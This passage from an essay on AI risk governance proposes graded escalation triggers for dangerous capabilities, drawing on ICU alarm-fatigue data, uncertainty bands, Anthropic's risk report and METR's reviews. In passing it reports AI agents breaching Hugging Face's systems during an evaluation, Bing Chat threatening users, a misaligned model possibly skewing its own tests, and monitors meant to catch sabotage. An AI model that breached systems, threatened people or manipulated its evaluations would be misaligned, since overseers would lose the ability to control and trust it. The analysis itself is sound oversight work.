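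Bolton and Katok's game fits this pattern. When protection was cheap, departing from the default meant taking the risk because the stated probability was low. When protection was expensive, players should have paid for it only if the probability was at least 75%. An AI company's default is usually to carry on, and responding to an upper-bound alarm means changing course because of a 5% chance. Neither version tested that combination, and the salting results suggest it is a hard case. Directors who see "5%" without the size of the possible loss may reasonably wonder why they were alerted.

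### Alarm fatigue in intensive care

Hospitals have a more extreme version of the problem. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units at a San Francisco hospital for 31 days. The monitors produced 2.56 million alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but there were still 187 audible alarms per bed per day, about one every eight minutes.

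Nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. The rate ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, which is quickly fatal without treatment, to 97% for one kind of slow heartbeat. A nurse who had learned to expect nine false alarms in ten would therefore badly underestimate how often a ventricular fibrillation alarm is real.

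True alarms often needed no response either. Not counting one unusual patient, the monitors correctly detected 168 episodes of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, but only 12 lasted the 30 seconds that would call for treatment. Similarly, if an AI company set a threshold too low to matter, people would learn to ignore the alarms even when a model really had crossed the threshold.

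A few patients also set off a large share of the alarms. One patient, whose heartbeat gave a weak signal on most of the monitor's leads, produced 45% of the alarms that the nurse scientists checked. Drew and colleagues thought the monitor could have avoided many of these by using every lead, including the one with a good signal. Another patient set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days, mainly because nobody had adjusted the monitor for a heart condition the staff already knew about. Much of the burden therefore came from a few faults that people could have fixed without making the monitors less sensitive to real emergencies.

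Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded to them. They do cite a 2010 death in which a patient's monitor sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. A later systematic review, *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, estimates that up to 85–99% of alarms are false or clinically insignificant and that nurses in intensive care spend 35% of their working time responding to alarms. It warns that the overload can lead them to respond late or not at all.

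### How much of this applies to a company board?

No published study appears to have tested how an AI company's board, or any comparable group of executives, responds to repeated alarms about dangerous capabilities, so evidence from other settings has to serve as a rough guide.

The hospital evidence applies least to boards. With the ten indicators described above, a board would receive roughly two false alarms a year. One intensive care bed produces more in a day than the board would receive in 90 years, so directors won't stop responding because of the number of false alarms. Staff who review automated alerts about a model's behavior may be in a position much closer to the nurses', and if they stop responding, a warning could fail to reach the board that depends on them.

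Tornado warnings are closer in frequency, but a family that shelters for a false alarm loses only a few minutes and feels relieved. Executives who delay a product because of one lose revenue and may have to explain the decision to investors, so they might lose patience faster than the households did. But directors can question the people who raised the alarm and read the evidence, which someone listening to a siren can't do.

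Past false alarms may also matter less than whether directors trust the people raising them. During the New Zealand cyclone, some councils declared emergencies, but one mayor refused and suggested that the country was becoming "woke" about such declarations. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) describes this as closer to a loss of trust in institutions than to warning fatigue. Similarly, executives who already think their company's safety team is too eager to delay products might treat each false alarm as proof, and fewer alarms would not settle the disagreement.

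If the staff state the probability honestly, a few false alarms should do little damage to their credibility. Suppose directors start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the alarm is well calibrated, with a crossing following 5% of the time, and a 50% chance that it is useless, with no crossing ever following. After three false alarms about unrelated thresholds, the chance that it is well calibrated falls only to 46%. If the staff had described each alarm as an even chance of a crossing, three false alarms would reduce it to 11%. Real directors may lose patience sooner than this calculation suggests. In one of the earlier salting experiments, where almost 60% of the adviser's warnings were false, students followed its advice for an average of only three nights.

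Alarm fatigue would have to be severe before the central rule became the safer choice. Suppose safeguards take six months to build and a company that ignores its first alarm always finishes too late. If the board acts on every alarm, the company finishes in time in 95% of cases under the upper-bound rule and 50% under the central rule. The central rule would do better only if the board ignored more than 47% of upper-bound alarms while acting on every central one.

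The results from Trainor and colleagues give a very rough idea of whether that could happen. Switching from the central rule to the upper-bound rule raises the share of alarms that are false from 50% to 95%. Suppose directors would act on 90% of alarms under the central rule, and that extra false alarms affect them as they seem to have affected the households. Under the upper-bound rule, they would then act on 79% of alarms using the estimate for any protective action, or 50% using the stronger estimate for sheltering. The company would be ready in time in 75% or 47% of cases, respectively, compared with 45% under the central rule.

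At the stronger estimate, fatigue would cancel almost all of the upper-bound rule's advantage. The calculation uses a survey of households to predict how a board would behave, and it does not account for directors who might dismiss the first alarm but act on a later one, when a crossing has become more likely. A company could replace the survey figures with its own by recording how long the board takes to act on each alarm and whether it carries out the agreed steps. If those responses slow down over several alarms, the company will have evidence of fatigue before a real crossing.

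## When does a wide band become an excuse for inaction?

If a company's uncertainty band is wide enough, the upper bound stays above the threshold at every check, and people come to treat the alarm as normal. Repeated false alarms can wear people down too, but there are breaks between them. A wide band can also lead to inaction when people argue that such vague evidence can't justify doing anything.

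### The alarm that never switches off

In the worked example, a band factor of 3 triggers the upper-bound rule 6.3 months before the central rule. A factor of 6 would trigger it four months earlier still, so the alarm would have been on for the past 8.3 months, since the best model had a time horizon of 2.4 hours. A factor of 20 would have triggered it more than 15 months ago, when the time horizon was about 42 minutes. Very wide bands occur because a test suite with few long tasks can't show what a strong model is unable to do.

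Raising the alarm that early may be right if the response takes few resources, but the alarm is either on or off. With a factor of 6, the chance of a crossing within six months would have risen from 5% when the alarm started to 37.5% today. A board that knew only that the alarm was on would not have known about this increase.

Anthropic's tests for automated research had reached a similar state by February 2026. A low score on these "rule-out" tests showed that a model was safely below the threshold, but a high score didn't show that it had crossed it. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that the model had roughly reached the scores at which the tests could no longer rule the threshold out. One of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests had the same problem, with the model scoring about 100%. Later models will presumably score at least as high, so the tests will continue to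 produce the same warning.

Anthropic then based its decision mainly on staff impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release the model but thought the system for making such decisions had broken down. He considered every other company's system worse.

Anthropic kept one response that did not depend on the tests, its promised report on sabotage risks. A company can also stop a permanent alarm by changing its trigger, as Google's framework allows, but it then needs evidence that the old trigger was wrong.

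### A survey that could not show a low risk

Anthropic's February risk report concluded, mainly from the staff survey, that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.

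Such a survey can support only the central rule. Respondents who put the chance at 1% or at 45% would have ticked the same box, so even 16 answers of "unlikely" could be consistent with a risk far above 5%. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1% or letting people write in any percentage.

Five of the 16 employees did not choose "unlikely" at first. If those five meant a chance of at least 50%, the group's average estimate was at least about 16%, even if the other eleven thought it impossible. Anthropic followed up with the five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. One never answered the question directly, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a negative answer.

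METR had no reason to think that the follow-up put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries. But some of the eleven may also have misunderstood the threshold, and a company that checks only the worrying answers will correct mistakes in only one direction. The wording may have had a similar effect, since the heading above the crucial question referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

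METR also thought the survey covered too narrow a range of dangers, because research could speed up enormously without being fully automated if AI did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but the evidence from public use was not available when Anthropic decided to release the model. A company that remembers only that the conclusion was correct may trust the same kind of survey when the risk is higher.

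### Does more uncertainty justify waiting?

Governments face a version of this problem, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments that act too early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to the risks. In July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, set up by the UN General Assembly, similarly warned in its *Preliminary Report* that governments that hold out for clear evidence may get it only after the chance to act has passed.

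The panel later applied this thinking to a real incident, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the experts did not predict a severe loss of control, but they also did not treat their uncertainty as evidence that people would stay in control.

Opponents of regulation have often used uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". It also quotes a 1990 paper in which Fred Singer called the science of climate change too uncertain to justify drastic action. *Climate 'uncertainty' is no excuse for climate inaction*, by Pancost and Lewandowsky,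 gives a later example from Britain, where former environment minister Owen Paterson cited "considerable uncertainty" about the effects of carbon emissions when he called on the country to scrap its climate targets.

This reasoning is wrong because a wider band can raise the chance of passing the threshold. In the worked example, if the central estimate stays at 28 hours but the band factor doubles from 3 to 6, the chance of passing the 40-hour threshold rises from 30% to 37.5%. The chance of passing 160 hours, four times the threshold, rises from 0.5% to 5.6%.

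Extra uncertainty makes an extreme outcome much more likely, but it only modestly changes the chance of crossing the threshold. It can't push that chance above 50% while the central estimate is below the threshold, so it can't trigger the rule based on the central estimate.

The extreme outcomes matter if harm grows with capability. The table uses invented losses of L for passing 40 hours without safeguards and 10 L for passing 160 hours.

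| Central estimate | Band factor | Chance of passing 40 hours | Chance of passing 160 hours | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 hours | 3 | 30% | 0.5% | 0.34 L |
| 28 hours | 6 | 37.5% | 5.6% | 0.88 L |
| 57 hours | 3 | 70% | 6% | 1.24 L |
| 57 hours | 6 | 62.5% | 17% | 2.15 L |

With a central estimate of 28 hours, doubling the band factor makes the average loss about two and a half times as large. A company that waits because the evidence has become vaguer is therefore waiting when the expected harm has gone up.

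### When the center is already above the threshold

If the trend continues, the central estimate will reach 57 hours in four months. Widening the band at that point would lower the chance of a crossing from 70% to 62.5%, because it would put more of the probability below 40 hours.

A company that escalates at a 5% or 50% chance would do so with either band, since the chance is above 50% in both. But a company that requires a 65% chance would escalate with the narrow band and wait with the wide one, so it could avoid escalating by having worse evidence.

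The effect is larger if the company wants to be 95% sure that a model will cross the threshold. It would then have to wait until the lower bound reached 40 hours. With a band factor of 3, that would happen in 8.3 months, just after the central path crosses the threshold. With a factor of 6, it would take 12.3 months.

The average loss still rises from 1.24 L to 2.15 L when the band widens, so the lower chance of a crossing would not mislead a company that compared expected losses with the cost of safeguards.

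### The same argument about climate change

In *Scientific uncertainty and climate change*, Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014) made the general case that uncertainty is a reason for more concern. They studied climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. When they kept its average at 3 °C and raised the standard deviation from 0.5 to 2.5 °C, the chance of more than 5 °C of warming rose from 0.06% to 14.5%.

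The chance of less than 2 °C also rose, from 0.9% to 42.5%, but this doesn't balance the bad news if the damage is convex, meaning that each extra degree does more damage than the one before. A bad surprise then adds more damage than an equally large good surprise prevents. When the researchers set damage equal to the square of the warming, the average damage rose from 9.3 to 14.8 units, although the average warming barely changed. This follows from Jensen's inequality, a theorem that applies to any convex damage function.

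Lewandowsky and colleagues held the mean fixed, whereas the table above holds the median fixed. A lognormal curve has a long upper tail, which pulls the mean above the median. If the curve widens and the mean stays the same, the median has to fall. In their simulation, the chance of more than 3 °C of warming fell from 46% to 36.5% as the curve widened.

The same thing happens in the worked example. If the mean of the original projection stays at 35 hours while the band factor doubles, the median falls to 19.5 hours and the chance of passing 40 hours drops from 30% to 26%. The average loss still rises, from 0.34 L to 0.50 L, because the chance of passing 160 hours goes up to 2.7%. A company that wanted to make its risk look smaller could therefore widen the band around the mean and report only the chance of passing 40 hours.

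Economists widely assume that climate damage is convex, but nobody has established this for AI. If a model that can do 40-hour research tasks already makes the worst outcomes possible, further capability may add little harm. A wide band would then matter mainly because it affects the chance of crossing that threshold.

Another of the group's results doesn't depend on damage being convex. If planners expect the sea to rise by half a meter, with a standard deviation of 0.36 meters, they have to raise coastal defenses by about one meter to keep the risk of flooding constant. Similarly, if an AI company wants to keep its trigger at a 5% chance of a crossing when the band factor rises from 3 to 6, it has to escalate at a central estimate of 6.7 hours instead of 13.3.

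Uncertainty also affects how strong the response needs to be. The second part of *Scientific uncertainty and climate change* found by simulation that greater uncertainty makes efforts to cut emissions more likely to miss a target such as 2 °C. Similarly, safeguards designed for the central estimate of an AI model's abilities are more likely to be too weak when the band is wide.

### Who gains from a wide band?

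Companies usually calculate their own bands. For Opus 4.6, three teams at Anthropic tested the model, a fourth criticized their findings, and the company's leaders made the decision. Under time pressure, staff also used the model to fix problems in its own tests. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence how people measured it, but did not think the risk was significant in this case.

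Under the upper-bound rule, a narrow band benefits a company that wants to avoid escalating. In the worked example, leaving out the uncertainty about future growth would have reduced the band factor from 3 to 2.5 and delayed the start of the alarm by a month. But to switch off today's alarm, the company would have to defend a factor below 1.4, which is less than the usual error in a single time horizon.

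If the rule requires strong proof, the same company gains from a wide band. If the alarm requires 95% certainty, doubling the factor postpones it by four months. The company can widen the band without falsifying anything by not paying for longer test tasks. An outsider would find it hard to tell this choice from an ordinary shortage of staff.

The central rule falls between these cases. The width of the band does not affect when the rule triggers, so the company has little reason to pay for better measurement, and it can still cite a wide band when critics ask why it is waiting.

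Safety staff may have the opposite interest. A wide band triggers the upper-bound rule sooner and gives them more influence over a release. They may sincerely believe the uncertainty is that large, and product managers may just as sincerely believe it is smaller. A board would have to compare each side's earlier bands with what actually happened, because it can't settle the matter by comparing motives.

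The upper-bound rule should reward measurement, as the EPA's cleanup rule does. But the reward disappears once a company applies the safeguards to every new model, because a narrower band would no longer save it anything. Its tests may then still be poor when the next threshold approaches. Anthropic said it was investing in harder cybersecurity tests and might build longer research tasks, so poor tests are not inevitable.

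A company can also keep the band wide for outsiders by withholding what it knows. According to Casper and colleagues, Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Bengio and colleagues note that developers know much more about their models than outsiders do and often have commercial reasons not to share that knowledge. A company might therefore have a fairly narrow band in private while critics and regulators, who see only the public evidence, are told that the matter is too uncertain for rules.

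Outside review helps only if the reviewer can publish. When METR reviewed the February report, Anthropic had the right to veto publication because the arrangement was still a pilot. Anthropic did not use the veto or remove any text. METR was free to mention that a review was under way, so a veto would have been noticeable. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact sensitive details but not block a whole review.

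### When poor evidence is a reason to wait

Many people ask for better evidence in good faith. Casper and colleagues cite an article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, who argue that the evidence for the risks behind any "highly committal" AI policy should meet a high standard. They also cite Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who object that nobody has past data to calibrate estimates of the risk from very advanced AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection also applies to the worked example, because its 5% and 30% depend on an assumed curve.

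Casper and colleagues reply that too high a standard of proof can make evidence harder to get. If a government won't require companies to disclose test results until someone proves that the models are dangerous, outsiders may never see the results that would prove it. They want governments to begin with rules that produce information. Their reply answers the objection for disclosure and testing, which are fairly cheap, but not for a ban or a long pause.

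Waiting is easier to justify when the evidence that a safeguard works is poor than when the evidence about the danger is poor. In the worked example, today's chance of a crossing is 30%, so a fully effective safeguard is worthwhile if the loss is more than 3.3 times the safeguard's cost. If the best estimate is that the safeguard would avert only a fifth of the loss, the loss must exceed 16.7 times the cost.

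Rules that are hard to change should also meet a higher standard before adoption. Some governments regulate models whose training used more than a threshold amount of computing power. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers, which may make those thresholds less effective. A legislature that takes years to amend a law has more reason to wait than a company that can change its safeguards in a week.

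A company may also be right to check a doubtful measurement before it takes a costly step. For example, a company with a 15-hour threshold would have done better to spend a few weeks on longer test tasks than to halt a product because of METR's first, overly wide interval for Claude Opus 4.5, as long as it kept the model secure in the meantime.

But the better evidence has to arrive before stronger models do, and the biology trial that Anthropic supported was too slow. In the worked example, the results of a nine-month study would arrive a month after the central path crossed the threshold.

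## What would a workable trigger look like?

A board learns little from an alarm that stays on for a year, and a study that finishes after the crossing comes too late to help. A company can reduce both problems by dividing its alarm into levels with different duties. The rule below illustrates this for the company in the worked example, using invented levels and deadlines.

### A ladder with three steps

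The company moves up a step as the chance of crossing the 40-hour threshold within six months grows.

| Step | Chance of a crossing | Time horizon at that point | Date in the example | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.7 hours | 4.3 months ago | Notify the risk owner and order better measurement |
| 2 | 20% | 8.1 hours | 1.2 months ago | Prepare safeguards and tell the board |
| 3 | 50%, or an observed crossing | 14.1 hours | In 2 months | Hold new models back until safeguards are in place |

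The chance today is 30%, so the company is on the second step. The third step also begins if a test puts an existing model's central estimate at 40 hours or more.

The risk owner is a manager personally responsible for one risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends this role. Sending the first alarm to one manager should reduce alarm fatigue on the board somewhat. The duties become expensive only as the chance rises, in line with the cost-loss model.

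Suppose the safeguards take six months to build and the company started 1.2 months ago, so it will finish in month 4.8. The third step begins in month two, so the hold lasts 2.8 months if the trend continues. During that time, the time horizon of the company's best model would grow from 14 hours to 23, still below 40. But if the tests can be wrong by a factor of 2.5 in either direction, the chance that the best model has already passed 40 hours is 3% when the hold begins and 16% when it ends. A company that thinks a hold at 3% is excessive could instead start the hold when that chance reaches a higher level. At 10%, the hold would begin in month 3.9 and last less than a month.

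The 40-hour threshold concerns automated research, so the hold has to cover the company's own use of a model as well as its release. Neither restriction prevents theft of the model, so the company also needs six months of security work. If that work began at the second step, there would be a 20% chance that a model would cross the threshold before it was finished, so it should start at the first step.

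### If the band widens or progress speeds up

The table shows where the company would be today if one part of the projection were different.

| Change to the example | Central estimate | Chance of a crossing | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 hours | 30% | 2 |
| Band factor of 6 | 28 hours | 37.5% | 2 |
| Band factor of 1.5 | 28 hours | 8% | 1 |
| Doubling time of 7 months | 18 hours | 12% | 1 |
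| Doubling time of 3 months | 40 hours | 50% | 3 |
| Doubling time of 2 months | 80 hours | 85% | 3 |

A wider band makes the first two steps start earlier but doesn't change when the third starts. With a factor of 6, the second step would have begun 3.3 months ago instead of 1.2, but the third would still be two months away. Poor measurement can therefore make the company test and prepare sooner, but it can't make the company hold back a product. Product managers may find that easier to accept than a rule that stops releases as soon as the upper bound reaches the threshold.

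Faster progress makes all three steps come sooner and closer together. The second step lasts 3.2 months if the doubling time is four months, but only 1.6 months if it is two months.

The pace of AI progress has already changed enough to matter. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that its capability index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began to grow 40% faster that October. If the growth of time horizons sped up by 40% today, the company's chance of a crossing would rise from 30% to 54%, and it would move to the third step even though its model had not changed. The two measures changed pace six months apart, so a company that watched only one might recalculate its ladder half a year late.

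### Deadlines and switch-off levels

An alarm without a deadline can stay under review until it no longer matters. The company in the example gives itself 30 days to confirm or close each alarm, and carries out the less burdensome duties in the meantime. It can close an alarm only by taking a new measurement or finding a specific error in the old one, not by moving the threshold. If the 30 days pass without a decision, the alarm counts as confirmed.

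The deadline has to be short because the danger grows while people deliberate. On the central path, the chance of a crossing rises from 20% at the start of the second step to 28% a month later and 47% after three months. A board that waited for its next quarterly meeting could let nearly the whole step pass.

An alarm can also turn on and off repeatedly when the estimate is close to a trigger. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 fell by a quarter after one change in the analysis. The same drop in the worked example, from 10 hours to 7.5, would lower the chance of a crossing to 17% and cancel the second step. The next measurement might reinstate that step, and engineers can't build safeguards if the order to build them keeps changing.

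The company therefore switches each step off at half the probability that switches it on. The second step begins at 20% and ends at 10%, so the measured time horizon would have to fall to 6 hours to end it. Suppose repeated measurements scatter by about 20% around a true value of 8.1 hours. If the step began and ended at the same 20% probability, half of the measurements would end it. With the lower switch-off level, only about 7% would.

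The disadvantage is that some alarms last too long. If the doubling time turned out to be seven months, the chance of a crossing would be 12%, and the company would stay on the second step even though a 12% chance would not have been enough to move it there.

### Keeping the band honest

A company that benefits from a wide band has little reason to improve its tests. The rule in the example requires new tests when measurement error alone exceeds a factor of 3. It doesn't count uncertainty about growth, which testing can't remove.

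This limit would have applied to some of METR's results. The ratios here compare the upper bound with the central estimate, adjusted to the 95th percentile of a lognormal distribution. Claude Opus 4.5's ratio was 3.3 on the first task suite and 2.0 after METR added longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.6's was 4.2. Claude Mythos Preview's ratio of 2.8 would have been within the limit, but METR could say only that the model's time horizon was at least 16 hours. An article on the Chinese site 53AI quotes METR as placing the model "at the upper end" of what it could measure without new tasks. The limit should therefore also cover any result that is only a minimum.

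METR's two updates of its test suite in 2026 came ten months apart. A company that waited until its band reached the limit to order tests could be without good ones for most of a year, so the ladder requires the company to order them at the first step. If the tests are not ready 90 days after the band reaches the limit, the company moves up one step, which leaves it with nothing to gain from keeping the band wide.

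A public score discourages bands that are too narrow. The company publishes its projections as it makes them and adds each measured result six months later. A simple score for a 90% band is its width plus 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside it, both measured in doublings. Lower scores are better.

Suppose the result in the worked example is 60 hours. The original band, from 9.4 to 85 hours, contains it, so its score is just its width, 3.2 doublings. A band with a factor of 1.5 is only 1.2 doublings wide, but it ends at 42 hours and misses the result by half a doubling, so it scores 11.2. A band with a factor of 6 contains the result but is wider than the original, so it scores 5.2. Over many projections, a company gets its best average score by publishing the 5th and 95th percentiles it actually believes. Anthropic already promises to publicly grade its progress on its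 safety goals, and it could do the same for its capability projections.

The last safeguard is to keep the calculation away from the team that wants to release the model. Campos and colleagues would separate the managers who make risk decisions from those who advise on them, because deadlines and performance targets can influence the decision-makers. They also want independent outsiders to check the evaluation methods and run their own tests.

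Outsiders can do this only if the company shares its data. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on nonpublic evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

### Published proposals for graded triggers

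The third step ends when safeguards are "in place", and a release team under pressure could interpret those words loosely. Campos and colleagues avoid this by setting thresholds in pairs, one for a key risk indicator (a measurable sign of danger, such as a test score) and one for a key control indicator (a measure of how well the safeguards work). If the risk indicator reaches its threshold and the control indicator hasn't reached its own, development stops until it does.

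Their invented example uses Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. If a model scores 60%, the company must maintain a specified level of security to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. Setting any two of the three levels (capability, safeguards and acceptable risk) determines the third. In the worked example, the company might require its monitoring to catch 95% of planted sabotage attempts, and the hold would end once the monitoring did so.

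Campos and colleagues also want evaluations to produce upper-bound estimates of capability, so that a model doesn't cross a threshold unnoticed. They expect companies to forecast which thresholds a model will cross before they train it, and to prepare safeguards in advance. They don't specify how likely a crossing has to be before that work starts, and the ladder is one way to specify it.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy says it may be sensible to add "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" for automated research, with less demanding versions of the same safeguards, but it doesn't define any. Google has such a lower tier, which it calls tracked capability levels. A model at a tracked level needs only an assessment of the remaining risk, rather than the safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) required at a critical level.

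Testing can also be done in stages. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers that trail the leading companies, starts with low-cost evaluations. It sets a general capability threshold first, then "pre-hazard" thresholds, and finally thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) applied a graded system to 18 models, sorting them into green, yellow and red zones. Green allows routine release with monitoring, yellow requires stronger safeguards and controlled release, and red means suspending development or release. In biology and chemistry, the lab could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone. The zone definitions don't specify what a company should do in that case, but a probability ladder does, provided that someone can estimate the probability.

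### Pacing development by a capability measure

In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose a series of industry-wide limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each limit, much as Campos and colleagues pair capabilities with controls. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

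OpenAI suggests perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss, as the shared measure. Companies could reach a fixed limit on it with little warning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A limit 0.05 below the current level would have been more than two years away at the old rate, but is less than four months away at the new one. To have safeguards ready in time, companies would need to project when they will reach each limit, with an uncertainty band.

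Perplexity also doesn't capture what models learn after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models whose weights anyone can download. With perplexity held constant, their capabilities still grew 52% as fast as those of the best such models, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. Ivanov warns that this may not apply to the leading companies' models. If a cap slowed progress as much in the worked example, the central path would cross the threshold in month 15 instead of month 8.

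Companies could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, so it would appear to be well within any limit. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. A company could also keep finding better training methods without using them, then improve very quickly once the limit was relaxed. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit would help if a reasonable third party judged compliance.

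Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, is more doubtful about perplexity as a limit. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss may be better suited to the first step of an escalation ladder, where an unexpected drop would only lead to more tests. A company has less reason to manipulate a measure that triggers tests than one that stops its training.

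### Percentile, probability or buffer?

A company can base its trigger on a percentile, a probability or a safety buffer, and with the same projection it can set all three to go off on the same day. They differ in how easy they are to understand and to manipulate, and in how much data they need.

| Rule | Clarity | Resistance to gaming | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed percentile | One line on a chart, but the alarm is only on or off | Weak if staff can leave out sources of uncertainty | A projection with a band |
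| Explicit probability | Shows how the danger grows, but small differences can look meaningful | Has the same weakness, with more levels to argue over | A projection with a full probability curve |
| Plain safety buffer | One test result against one fixed number | Stronger, since there is no band to adjust, but the company can still choose easy tests or move the line | One measurement, plus a regular check on the pace of progress |

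Koessler and colleagues argue that stating the acceptable risk in advance makes motivated reasoning about it harder. But motivated reasoning may then influence the risk estimate instead. Staff would need a band factor below 1.4 to switch off the 95th-percentile alarm today, but a factor below 2 would be enough to bring the chance of a crossing under 20%. The lower switch-off level helps, because once a second step has begun, it ends only if the factor is below 1.6.

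The buffer's weakness is that it goes out of date. In the worked example, a line at 8.1 hours corresponds to a 20% chance of a crossing. If progress became 40% faster, the chance would already be 41% when a model reached that line. With a doubling time of two months, it would be 76%.

A company can combine the strengths of both by setting its steps as probabilities and then converting them into hours. Evaluators would then compare each test result with 4.7, 8.1 and 14.1 hours instead of calculating a new probability each time. These figures should expire after three months, or sooner if the pace changes or the band widens.

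### Does the ladder claim too much precision?

The ladder's percentages look more exact than the evidence allows. METR has published doubling times of 212, 131 and 89 days for different periods. In the worked example, these imply chances of 12%, 26% and 52%, so the company could be on any of the three steps depending on which trend it trusts.

The threshold is uncertain too. If the danger begins at 28 hours instead of 40, the chance of crossing that level is 50%. If it begins at 57 hours, the chance is 15%.

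A deeper problem, which Lewis (2026) raises in *General capability*, is that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no scale on which one more unit always means the same increase. A company can check whether a model has crossed a threshold by knowing only which of two levels is higher, but to project when a model will cross it, the company has to assume that going from 10 hours to 20 is comparable to going from 20 to 40. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that linking capabilities to amounts of risk also remains difficult.

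These are good reasons not to treat 19% and 21% as different, but a company that abandons the ladder still has to decide when to start preparing. The steps are about three months apart on the central path, so being wrong by one step usually means acting about three months too early or too late. Giving METR's three trends equal weight produces an average of 30%, the same as the original projection, though that is partly luck. Directors should see all three figures as well as the average, which alone would hide how much the trends differ.

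Some dangers have no measure that a company can project as easily as the time horizon. In biology, for example, Shanghai AI Lab could not confidently place most of the models it tested in a zone, and an estimated 20% chance of a crossing might be little more than a guess. A company in that position may do better with a rule like the one in Anthropic's earlier policy, which required action unless staff could show that a crossing was unlikely.
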